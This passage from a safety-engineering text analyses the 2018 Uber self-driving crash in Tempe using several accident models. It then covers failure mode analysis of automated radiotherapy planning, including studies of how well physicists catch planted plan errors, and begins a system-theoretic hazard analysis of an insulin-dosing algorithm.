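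## The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe under three accident models

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car under the control of Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software made a mistake. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's sensor logs and on video from a camera facing the operator.

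### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was about 350 feet ahead, walking from the central reservation towards the car's lane. The software tracked her until the crash but kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
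| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and left lane, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
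| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and gradual slowing |

The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. The goal of a bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it had no evidence that the object was moving. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

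Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when that second began. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

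By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, constant braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 18 miles per hour. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so even without the delay the car would have hit Herzberg at 30 miles per hour or more.

The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the car's 39 minutes on public roads. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators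 recorded events, but its data showed no interaction at that time.

### The checks that Uber had removed

Uber's test cars used to carry two people. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other followed the car's path on a laptop and recorded unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said a new tablet had made recording simple enough for the driver to do alone, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, kept the second person, according to Fortune (2019).

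Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, gives a different reason, that false detections would have made the ride erratic. He wrote before the board's final report, which gives that concern as the reason for the one-second delay instead. By December 2018, Uber had resolved the incompatibility by changing its radars' frequency and working out with Volvo which command would take priority.

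Volvo's emergency braking system would probably have prevented the collision or greatly reduced its speed. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Without any action by the driver, the system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 miles per hour, the highest speed at which the system could protect pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, then reproduced the crash on a closed course, at the same speed and with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

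Supervisors could also check on operators by watching videos of them at work, but they rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The board found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

### As a chain of events

Stanton, a professor of human factors engineering at Southampton, analysed the crash using eight methods, including a timed sequence and a fault tree, which both treat it as a chain of events. His fault tree has three events under its top AND gate: Herzberg crossed at an unsuitable place, the emergency braking did not activate, and the operator intervened too late, so preventing any one of them would have prevented the collision.

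In this account, most of the blame falls on Herzberg and the operator, the people closest to the collision. The methamphetamine level in Herzberg's blood strongly indicated impairment, and four signs on the central reservation prohibited crossing. The remedies are cheap and specific. Stanton suggests that drivers put their phones in the glovebox before setting off. The city of Tempe removed a decorative brick path that had looked like a route across the central reservation, and put rocks in its place.

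A chain-of-events model depends on the quality of the record. Tempe's police chief at first thought the crash unavoidable, a view that IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* described as hard to reconcile with blaming the driver. In the dashcam video, Herzberg seems to appear suddenly on a dark street, but board investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much further than the video suggested. Stanton's fault tree attributes the absence of braking entirely to the disabled Volvo system, but the board later established that Uber's software had its own emergency braking and had withheld it.

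The fault tree includes some causes from before the last six seconds. Under the operator's late intervention, Stanton lists eight-hour shifts, repetitive work, being alone in the car and complacency about the automation. An analyst who asks why the operator was watching television can therefore reach Uber's staffing decision, but the method does not require the analyst to ask.

### As layers with holes

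In the Swiss cheese model, six layers should have protected Herzberg: the software's predictions, its emergency braking, Volvo's braking, the operator, a second person in the car and supervisors who watched the videos. Uber had removed two of these layers, and the others had holes. The blame moves from the operator to the people who designed the test programme, and the remedy is to restore the missing layers and repair the rest.

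The layers also depended on one another. Uber relied on the operator to step in during an emergency while its software held back braking and Volvo's system was off, so three apparent safeguards all depended on her attention, which made it a common cause of failure. The board cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, and this operator had completed the route 73 times under computer control.

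Stanton also used a classification scheme based on the Swiss cheese model, which sorts failures into unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision and organisational influences. It led him to examine the operator's workload. She had to watch the road, the instruments and the tablet, record problems and be ready to take over. At the organisational level, he found that Uber had failed to identify risky behaviour in its test programme.

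Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, combines the Swiss cheese model with a checklist of management failures and looks for biases at every level from engineers to government. He warns that people who know how an accident ended overestimate what they would have foreseen. This warning hardly applies to Uber's failure to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way. Uber's cars had also driven the route about 50,000 times. Hindsight is a more serious problem in judging Uber's removal of the second person from the car, because no comparable crash had shown Uber how much that person contributed to safety.

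### As a control structure

Investigators who use STAMP have a method of their own, called CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP). *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists it among the four systems methods most widely used to study accidents. The investigator draws the levels of control, finds where each controller acted unsafely or failed to act, and asks what information or pressure made that action seem reasonable at the time. Applied to the board's findings, it gives this structure:

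| Controller | Unsafe action or omission | What the controller lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Held back hard braking | Herzberg's earlier positions after each change of class |
| Operator | Braked after the impact | A view of the road, and any alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Supervisors | Did not stop her using the phone | Regular review of the videos |
| Uber's managers | Relied on one operator in emergencies | A safety manager to assess the risk |
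| State of Arizona | Allowed the tests without reviewing them | An application describing Uber's safeguards |
| Federal regulator | Set no standard for the tests | Compulsory safety reports from developers |

CAST requires an explanation of why the operator, a trained employee, would watch television at the wheel. Almost all the feedback she received suggested that her way of working was acceptable. She had seen the car complete the route safely many times, nobody had reprimanded her, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

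Uber's managers made most of the decisions that produced this situation. BTW Media points out that they chose the routes, the maximum speed, the number of people in each car and how often supervisors would inspect the videos. Arizona, at the next level up, required no application from them. An order the governor signed on 1 March 2018 required a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside, but not from companies with an operator on board. The state in effect treated the operator's presence as a sufficient safeguard, without any information about whether it was sufficient. Uber had come to Arizona after a dispute with California, which required permits, so it could also choose the weaker regulator.

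Stanton's own STAMP analysis finds failures at every level and concludes that they concerned control more than feedback. The board's later evidence suggests that feedback mattered more than the analysis concluded. The software gave no alert when it began to hold back braking, and supervisors did not watch the videos. These omissions suggest three remedies: an alarm as soon as the software detects an emergency, a camera that immediately reports a distracted operator, and a state review of how the company intends to keep its operators attentive.

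Slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, follow Leveson in treating the domino and Swiss cheese models as different drawings of the same chain of events. In this case the two models did lead to different remedies, because counting layers gives an analyst a reason to ask about the second operator, which a timeline does not. Only the control structure leads directly to Arizona's exemption for cars with someone inside, but it is less helpful for setting priorities. All six rows look equally important, although the evidence that Volvo's braking would have saved Herzberg is much stronger than the evidence that a federal report would have. All three versions rely largely on the same investigation, so their agreement that Uber's supervision was poor does not count as three separate findings.

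### Would a second operator have prevented the death?

The answer depends partly on whether anyone could have stopped the car in time. Herzberg came into a driver's normal field of view as the car left the bend before the crash site, and the board calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. This estimate seems cautious because it allows the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in that time. Allowing for the shorter distance gives the driver about 2.6 seconds.

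In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Green rejects a similar conclusion by the Tempe police that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash. He considers their visibility test misguided and thinks they misread the research when estimating reaction time. In the test, an officer driving at 5 miles per hour saw a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, which does not show when an unprepared driver at 44 miles per hour would have noticed her. Green also objects to applying data about ordinary drivers to people who supervise a self-driving car. This objection is a good reason to doubt how quickly a lone operator would have reacted, even with her eyes on the road.

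A second person would have faced further obstacles. Their main job was to record events, so they might have been looking at the laptop. They would also have had to notice Herzberg, shout, and wait for the driver to look up and brake, all within two or three seconds. Stanton therefore recommends controls for both occupants, since without them the second person would have been like a driving instructor with no brake pedal.

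But a second operator could have prevented the crash much earlier by making it hard for the driver to watch television. Uber dismissed people for using phones and encouraged operators to report each other, so a colleague in the next seat would have had to tolerate a programme playing for 39 minutes. The board describes the second operator as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities as well as another pair of eyes. Without the programme, the driver would have had more reason to look at the road.

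A second operator would therefore probably have prevented the death, mainly by keeping the first one attentive. The evidence is indirect, and the board says only that removing the second person reduced the safeguards. Uber's 18 phone violations could provide a better test, since they cover months with two people in each car and months with one. If nearly all of them happened after Uber removed the second operator, that would be strong evidence that a second operator deters phone use, but the board doesn't break them down by crew size.

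### The board's finding and the prosecution

The board's statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors listed next are Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the board attributes to a poor safety culture. Herzberg's crossing while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight come last. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He described both Uber's decision to drop the second person and the operator's use of her phone as "complacency".

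By law, the board does not assign blame, and nobody can use its reports as evidence in a claim for damages. The criminal case followed the chain of events. Green observes in *Death By Uber 1* that prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, while Uber escaped all liability. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family, and in 2019 an Arizona county attorney concluded that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

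### What Uber and regulators changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. It put two people in each car again and left Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber's engineers removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

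Uber also created a safety department separate from the development teams and began introducing a formal safety management system, which it expected to complete by 2024. Before then, it sold the self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, so it is unknown whether the organisational changes would have lasted in the programme the board had examined.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 the state had not changed its rules for other companies testing with an operator on board. In guidance published in July 2018, partly in response to the crash, Pennsylvania asked for two operators at speeds above 25 miles per hour, or one with enhanced training. Pennsylvania's permits were voluntary, though all six companies testing there had one. California had required permits since 2014.

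The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had relied on developers to volunteer reports on their own safety measures. By late 2019, only 16 had done so, although 62 companies held permits to test in California with an operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA make the reports compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona have experts review applications before allowing tests. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order gives regulators more information about harm that has already happened, but it does not provide the review before testing that the board wanted.

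California has since passed a law for cars that have no operator to hold responsible. Assembly Bill 1777, signed in 2024, allows police from July 2026 to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car that is driving itself breaks a traffic law.

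## Failure mode analysis of automated radiotherapy planning

A hospital that wants software to plan its radiotherapy has to ask how each step could go wrong before anyone receives a dose, whereas the Tempe crash investigators began after a death. Hospitals usually do this with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each step of a process can fail and scores each failure.

### Planning by hand and by software

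Radiotherapy beams damage healthy tissue as well as tumours, so staff plan each patient's treatment in advance. They first scan the patient in the treatment position, with small markers on the skin that fix the isocentre, the point where the beams will meet. An oncologist prescribes the dose, in grays (Gy), and outlines the tumour and the areas where it may have spread. The oncologist or a colleague also outlines the nearby organs. Because patients and their organs move, staff enlarge the target outline by a few millimetres to get the planning target volume. A planner then sets the direction, shape and strength of the beams, and keeps adjusting them until the target gets enough radiation and the organs do not get too much. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which this last step took between 33 minutes and two and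 a half hours.

The oncologist reviews the finished plan, a medical physicist checks it separately, and the therapists see it again at the machine. Physicists also check the patient's record every week during treatment and again at the end, as *AAPM task group report 275.S* describes. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which the physicist's review before treatment caught 63 percent of errors, while all the checks together caught 97 percent.

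MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed the Radiation Planning Assistant to automate outlining and beam design for hospitals in low- and middle-income countries, which have too few specialists. Court, Smit and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software*. Staff scan the patient, enter the physician's prescription and the type of treatment in a web form, and upload the scan. The software outlines the structures and produces a plan. Staff then download the plan into the hospital's own planning system, recalculate the dose for their machine, adjust the plan if necessary and put it through the usual checks. Risk studies of the tool have often found incorrect data entry to be the most likely failure.

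The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared the tool, and hospitals had used it on patients for more than a year by early 2026. The ARCHERY trial tested it with more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia. King's College London reports in *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026) that it planned treatment to a high standard in over 95 percent of cervical cancer cases and 85 percent of prostate cancer cases. Someone has to recognise the other 15 percent of prostate plans, which did not meet that standard. Kovalchuk, Court and colleagues report in *Global spotlight editorial* (2026) that Laurence Court, the tool's lead developer, expects people to keep supervising such software, especially in complex or unusual cases.

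### How FMEA works

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, set out the method, which has five steps once a hospital has chosen a process to study:

1. A team from several professions maps the process.
2. For each step, the team lists the failure modes, which are the ways the step can go wrong, with their causes and effects.
3. It gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10: severity (how much harm it could do), occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detectability (how likely it is to go unnoticed).
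4. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.
5. Starting with the highest numbers, it looks for ways to make the failures rarer, less harmful or easier to catch.

The name "detectability" is confusing because a high score means a failure is hard to detect. The standard scales for radiotherapy come from *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* (American Association of Physicists in Medicine), by Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016).

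Human checks enter the formula through the detectability score. Suppose that planning software occasionally puts the isocentre in the wrong place, and the team scores this 9 for severity and 3 for occurrence. If reviewers catch the mistake easily, it scores 2 for detectability, and the risk priority number is 9 × 3 × 2 = 54. Some years later, the reviewers trust the software and look less closely. The detectability score is now 8, and the risk priority number has risen to 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, although the software makes no more mistakes than before.

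The risk priority number (RPN) also understates how much the risk has grown. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* (Kim, Juneja and Viscariello, 2024) translates some detectability scores into percentages. A check that misses 16 percent of errors scores 8. Three such independent checks together miss 0.16³, or about 0.4 percent, and the score falls below 3. A change from 2 to 8 therefore means that at least 40 times as many errors reach patients, while the RPN only quadruples.

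### The trouble with multiplying ranks

Shebl and colleagues object that the scores are only ranks. Nobody has shown that a severity of 8 is twice as bad as a 4, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. A mild failure scored 3 × 3 × 6 gets 54, the same as the grave but easily caught isocentre error. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to a failure scored 3 × 8 × 8 but only 24 to one scored 8 × 3 × 8, although both start at 192.

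The usual defence of the risk priority number is that it is only meant to help a team choose what to discuss first. Kim and colleagues quote the task group's description of its purpose, to "direct attention to failures that are most in need" of quality management. *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* reports that one clinic used FMEA before introducing a new form of treatment and valued the open discussion it prompted, especially the views of staff who had not designed the workflow. The defence is reasonable if the team also discusses every grave failure, whatever its number, but weaker if the team runs out of time halfway down the list or ignores everything below a cut-off. It also does not justify comparing hospitals by their numbers, because *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that the scales differed between studies and warned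 against analysing the published scores.

Incomplete lists of possible failures are a more serious problem than bad arithmetic, because no formula can rank a failure that is not listed. Shebl and colleagues compared two English hospital teams' failure analyses for two antibiotics with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Seven of the incidents were missed doses, which neither team had listed as a possible failure. Other researchers have applied STPA to adaptive radiotherapy or used language models to draft an FMEA, and either approach might produce a fuller list.

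### The 2019 analysis of the Radiation Planning Assistant

Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, applied FMEA to an early version of the tool that planned a four-beam treatment for cervical cancer. Three physicists and an oncologist mapped 30 steps, from the scan to the physician's approval. The physicists then listed 68 failure modes with 113 causes and scored each cause separately. They had run the software on about 500 patients' scans and could count how often some errors occurred, but most of the listed failures had never happened in testing, so they estimated those scores.

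They scored everything twice. The first set of scores assumed a clinic with its ordinary manual reviews. The second assumed three kinds of added check: a separate program that repeated a step by a different method, an automatic comparison with expected values, and prompts that guided staff through the manual review. These were the highest-ranked failures, with the scores in the order severity × occurrence × detectability:

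| Failure | Cause | Ordinary reviews | With added checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isocentre in the wrong place | Other objects on the skin, such as wires | 9 × 7 × 8 = 504 | 9 × 7 × 5 = 315 |
| Beam edges in the wrong place | Software error | 7 × 10 × 6 = 420 | 7 × 10 × 4 = 280 |
| Physician does not review the plan fully | Human error | 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 | 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 |
| Isocentre in the wrong place | Software error | 9 × 4 × 8 = 288 | 9 × 4 × 4 = 144 |
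| Scan does not cover enough of the body | Human error or a large patient | 8 × 5 × 7 = 280 | 8 × 5 × 6 = 240 |
| Prescription left at the usual value by mistake | Human error | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 |

The added checks reduced the average risk priority number from 91 to 68, and the number of causes scoring 200 or more from 15 to 7. They helped most with software errors but did not reduce the risk of a physician skimming the plan or someone forgetting to change the prescription, so both causes moved up the ranking. Kisling and colleagues also reviewed all 22 causes with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever their risk priority number, a sensible precaution against the ties that Shebl and colleagues describe.

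The physicists estimated the improvement rather than measuring it. They judged each added check to be very, moderately or somewhat effective, and assumed that it would miss 20, 50 or 80 percent, respectively, of the errors that had previously gone undetected. Their score of 3 for an incomplete physician's review also looks optimistic, because on their scale it means that fewer than 0.15 percent of plans get an incomplete review.

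In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (De Kerf, Barragan-Montero and colleagues, 2025), eight European radiotherapy centres scored the risks of an imaginary service in which software did everything between the scan and a single manual review at the end. After each centre's scores were adjusted to a scale from 0 to 1, the manual review had the highest average risk, 0.46, just ahead of automatic outlining at 0.44. The software that passed work from one step to the next scored 0.07. The centres feared that staff who no longer outlined organs or designed plans would lose the skill to judge them, which was Bainbridge's third premise. They were most concerned about medium-sized errors, since large ones are easy to see and small ones do little harm. However, the imaginary service had no automated checks, so the final review mattered more than it would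 with the safeguards that Kisling and colleagues added.

### Replacing opinions with counts

Kim and colleagues offer a way for a clinic to measure detectability from its own records, if it checks for the same error twice. Let *N*₁ be the number of errors that the first check catches and *N*₂ the number that the second catches among those left. If both checks are equally good, each catches this share of the errors that reach it:

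1 − *N*₂ / *N*₁

Across 2,358 plans in Kim and colleagues' clinic, the first check found eight dose calculation errors and the second found two more. Each check therefore caught an estimated 75 percent of the errors that reached it, and the two together missed 0.25², or about 6 percent. A national panel of experts had estimated that about 2 percent would be missed. Kim and colleagues do not consider the two figures inconsistent, because they recorded only ten errors, but they conclude that dose calculation errors were more common in their clinic than the panel had assumed.

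The formula is unreliable if both checks can miss the same errors. In the same clinic, the first check caught every recorded case of a wrong target dose, a success rate of 100 percent. Kim and colleagues suggest that a clinic in this position might drop the second check. But an error that both physicists miss is not recorded, so the rate would be 100 percent even if both had missed some wrong doses. Finding out whether this happens requires planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

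### Can physicists catch errors in automated plans?

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested this question with a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant that plans prostate cancer treatment. The user enters the prescription and margins, and the software does the rest of the planning. Five clinical physicists from one institution, with three months to ten years of experience, each reviewed plans for the same 20 patients. Ten of the patients had deliberately difficult scans, which gave the reviewers other problems to find.

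The physicists had a written standard of 60 Gy to the prostate, with a margin of 4 mm towards the back and 6 mm in every other direction. According to the list of cases, two plans prescribed 66 Gy and four used a margin of 3 mm all round. One of these plans had both errors. The physicists worked in their usual planning software and were told to assume that a physician had already reviewed each plan. They did not see the form on which the user had entered the data, because Court and colleagues assumed that reviewers might not look at it in practice.

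A margin that is too small is hard to notice because people judge the plan against the target defined by that margin. The software planned for the smaller target and met every dose objective for it. For the correct target, the minimum dose to 98 percent of the volume around the prostate fell from a median of 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy. One wrong entry both caused the underdose and made the coverage check pass, so it was a common cause, as in the Bhopal and overloaded clinic examples.

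The reviewers caught 80 percent of the wrong prescriptions and never questioned a correct one. The paper's text counts three wrong prescriptions where its list of cases shows two, so the percentage rests on 15 opportunities at most. The results for margins were much worse. Converted from percentages to counts, they were:

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught (of 4) | Correct margins flagged as wrong (of 16) |
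|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 11 |
| E | 4 | 14 |

Physicists A and B never commented on margins. The other three caught every error, but E did so by objecting to 18 of the 20 plans. A random pick of 18 plans would include all four errors 63 percent of the time, so E's perfect score is almost no evidence that E can recognise a wrong margin. C's score is better evidence, because C objected to ten plans, and a random pick of ten would include all four errors only about 4 percent of the time. But even C would be hard to rely on in a clinic. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, C would send back about 37 correct plans for each wrong one, and colleagues would probably stop taking the objections seriously.

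Court and colleagues tried two ways of making the margins easier to check. For the second ten patients, they included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the name of each target volume. The reviewers seem not to have noticed, possibly because they did not expect to find this information there. The physicists then reviewed the first ten patients again, with an extra outline showing a 5 mm margin for comparison. One who had ignored margins began to flag them, but the reviewers did not get better at recognising correct ones.

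Margins are harder to check than prescriptions, partly because a reviewer has to assess a distance in three dimensions around an irregular shape instead of comparing two numbers. Two of the physicists measured the margins with an on-screen ruler. The third recreated them in the planning system, which calculates margins slightly differently from the Radiation Planning Assistant, so correct margins looked wrong.

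The study was small and tested only the physicist's review, not the physician's or the therapists'. A quarter of the plans contained errors, which gave the reviewers more reason to be suspicious than they would have in a real clinic. Court and colleagues argue that more testing is unlikely to change their conclusion. That is plausible for the finding that some physicists do not check margins at all, which agrees with an earlier national survey. But the rate of false alarms varied too much between three people to be treated as settled.

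The study also had no comparison with plans made by hand, so it cannot show that automation made reviewers worse at catching margin errors, which physicists already considered hard to check. But automation does make this weakness in review more important. A human planner works with the target outline for an hour or more and may notice that it is too tight. In a fully automated service nobody does this work, so the final review has to catch the error.

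If the physicist's review were the only check, wrong margins would get the worst detectability score, 10, because reviewers missed 40 percent of them. Wrong prescriptions, of which reviewers missed 20 percent, would score at least 8. Kisling and colleagues had given wrong prescriptions a 6 or a 7, though their scores allowed for other checks.

### What the developers recommend

After the experiment, the participants discussed remedies. Court and colleagues list six, roughly in order of how well they expect them to work:

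1. The software fills in each hospital's standard margins, so that nobody has to type them.
2. It warns users as soon as they change a margin, and tells them that later reviewers are unlikely to catch a mistake.
3. Reviewers use a checklist of high-risk items.
4. A separate program verifies the margins in the hospital's own planning system.
5. Training teaches users what manual review can and cannot catch.
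6. The user guide contains warnings.

The developers are adding the first two to the tool. Both are meant to prevent the error when the form is filled in instead of relying on someone to find it later, which makes sense given the results. But standard values also carry a risk. In the 2019 analysis, a prescription wrongly left at its usual value scored 252, while one wrongly changed from that value scored 162, because the physicists thought the first mistake was more likely and harder to spot. A patient who needs an unusual margin could likewise get the standard one, and the proposed warning would not appear because nobody would have changed the value.

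### Did checklists help?

Nealon and colleagues had already tested the third remedy on plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant. Eight physicists first reviewed ten plans as they normally would. Five of the plans contained planted errors, such as treatment on the wrong side of the body or too high or low a dose. Two weeks later, the physicists reviewed ten different plans with a 90-item checklist. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68 percent) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88 percent) with it. Detection of wrongly scaled doses rose from 25 to 75 percent, and detection of a treated area that did not match the prescription rose from 50 to 100 percent. But everyone used the checklist in the second round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

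Most of the physicists found the list too long, so Nealon and colleagues cut it to 18 items. They then randomly assigned trainee physicists to review ten plans with or without it. The eight trainees without the list caught 21 of 40 errors (53 percent), and the six with it caught 21 of 30 (70 percent). The difference was not statistically significant by the conventional standard (*p* = 0.08), and some members of the checklist group had dropped out. Together, the two experiments suggest that checklists probably raise detection by roughly 20 percentage points. But even with the list, only one of the six trainees noticed that the treated area did not match the prescription, and none of the trainees without it did.

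The experiments also give reason to doubt the last two remedies. Only 60 percent of the physicists and 29 percent of the trainees had gone through all the training material, even though they had volunteered for a study of the tool.

Nealon and colleagues reported how many errors people caught, but not how often they objected to correct plans. For margins, objections to correct plans were the larger problem. A checklist would have reminded physicists A and B to check the margins, but C, D and E did check them and could not reliably tell a correct margin from a wrong one. A program might do better, because Court and colleagues expect two planning systems to agree on a margin to within 1 mm, and the planted error made the prostate margin 3 mm too small in most directions. A program that ignored differences of up to 1 mm should catch the error without flagging correct plans, provided it took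 the right margin from the hospital's written standard and not from the form where someone had typed the wrong one.

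## Finding unsafe control actions in insulin dosing and sepsis warnings

An FMEA team finds an error like the wrong radiotherapy margin only if someone thinks of it while listing how each step can fail. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), Leveson's method based on STAMP, starts instead with the losses that people want to prevent. The analyst then asks which commands, in which circumstances, could lead to those losses.

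*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to two medical AI research projects. One is a learning algorithm, under development in Canada, that would set insulin doses for people with diabetes without anyone approving each dose. The other, from a hospital in the Netherlands, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in premature babies. It is designed to warn a clinician, who decides what to do, but during the research it was running in the background and clinicians were not using its output.

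The STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) divides the method into four steps:

1. Name the losses, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Find the loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might not take effect.

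Analysts go back to earlier steps as they learn more, and use the results to write requirements for the design.

### Insulin: losses and hazards

Insulin lowers blood glucose. Too much can make a person unconscious within hours, and too little lets glucose rise enough to damage the body. Some people with diabetes wear an artificial pancreas, which consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and software that connects them. The Canadian researchers want the software to use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher score, called the reward. They hope to tailor doses to people whom clinical trials tend to leave out, such as those with several illnesses.

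Rismani and colleagues list four losses: death or injury, a poorer quality of life, inefficiency and wasted money. They name two hazards for the device in use:

- it gives the patient more insulin than needed at the time;
- it gives the patient less insulin than needed at the time.

Both hazards describe a state of the whole system, as the handbook recommends. "The sensor fails" would not qualify, because it is only one possible cause. An analyst who started from sensor failure could overlook cases in which the sensor works but the dose is still wrong.

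The first type of constraint rules out the hazard, so the device must not give more insulin than the patient needs. Leveson and Thomas add a second type for when the hazard occurs anyway. If the device has given too much insulin, someone or something must detect this and raise the patient's glucose in time. The second constraint is especially important because a pump cannot take insulin back.

### Insulin: the control structure

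Rismani and colleagues drew separate diagrams for the device in use, the design of the algorithm and the patient's care. Together they give this structure:

| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chooses the reward, training environment and inputs | Algorithm | Results from simulated patients, advice from a doctor |
| Physician | Prescribes the device | Patient's treatment | Information about the patient's condition |
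| Caregiver | Looks after the patient and steps in if necessary | Patient | The device's alerts, the patient's appearance |
| Algorithm | Sets the amount and time of each dose | Pump | Glucose readings |
| Pump | Delivers the insulin | Patient | None directly from the patient |

The patient receives insulin and supplies glucose readings through the sensor, but cannot directly tell the algorithm or the pump anything else. Someone who is about to go running, or who has just vomited a meal, cannot warn the device that the next dose should be smaller. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the control structure sometimes makes such a flaw obvious before the analyst takes the next step.

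### Insulin: unsafe control actions

A full description of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because almost every command is safe in some contexts. For example, an insulin dose that suits a patient after a large meal could kill the same patient at bedtime.

Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions in the device itself. The examples below build on theirs, with contexts added for illustration:

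| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The pump delivers no insulin while glucose is rising after a meal | Too little insulin |
| Given | The algorithm sets a meal-sized dose when glucose is already falling | Too much insulin |
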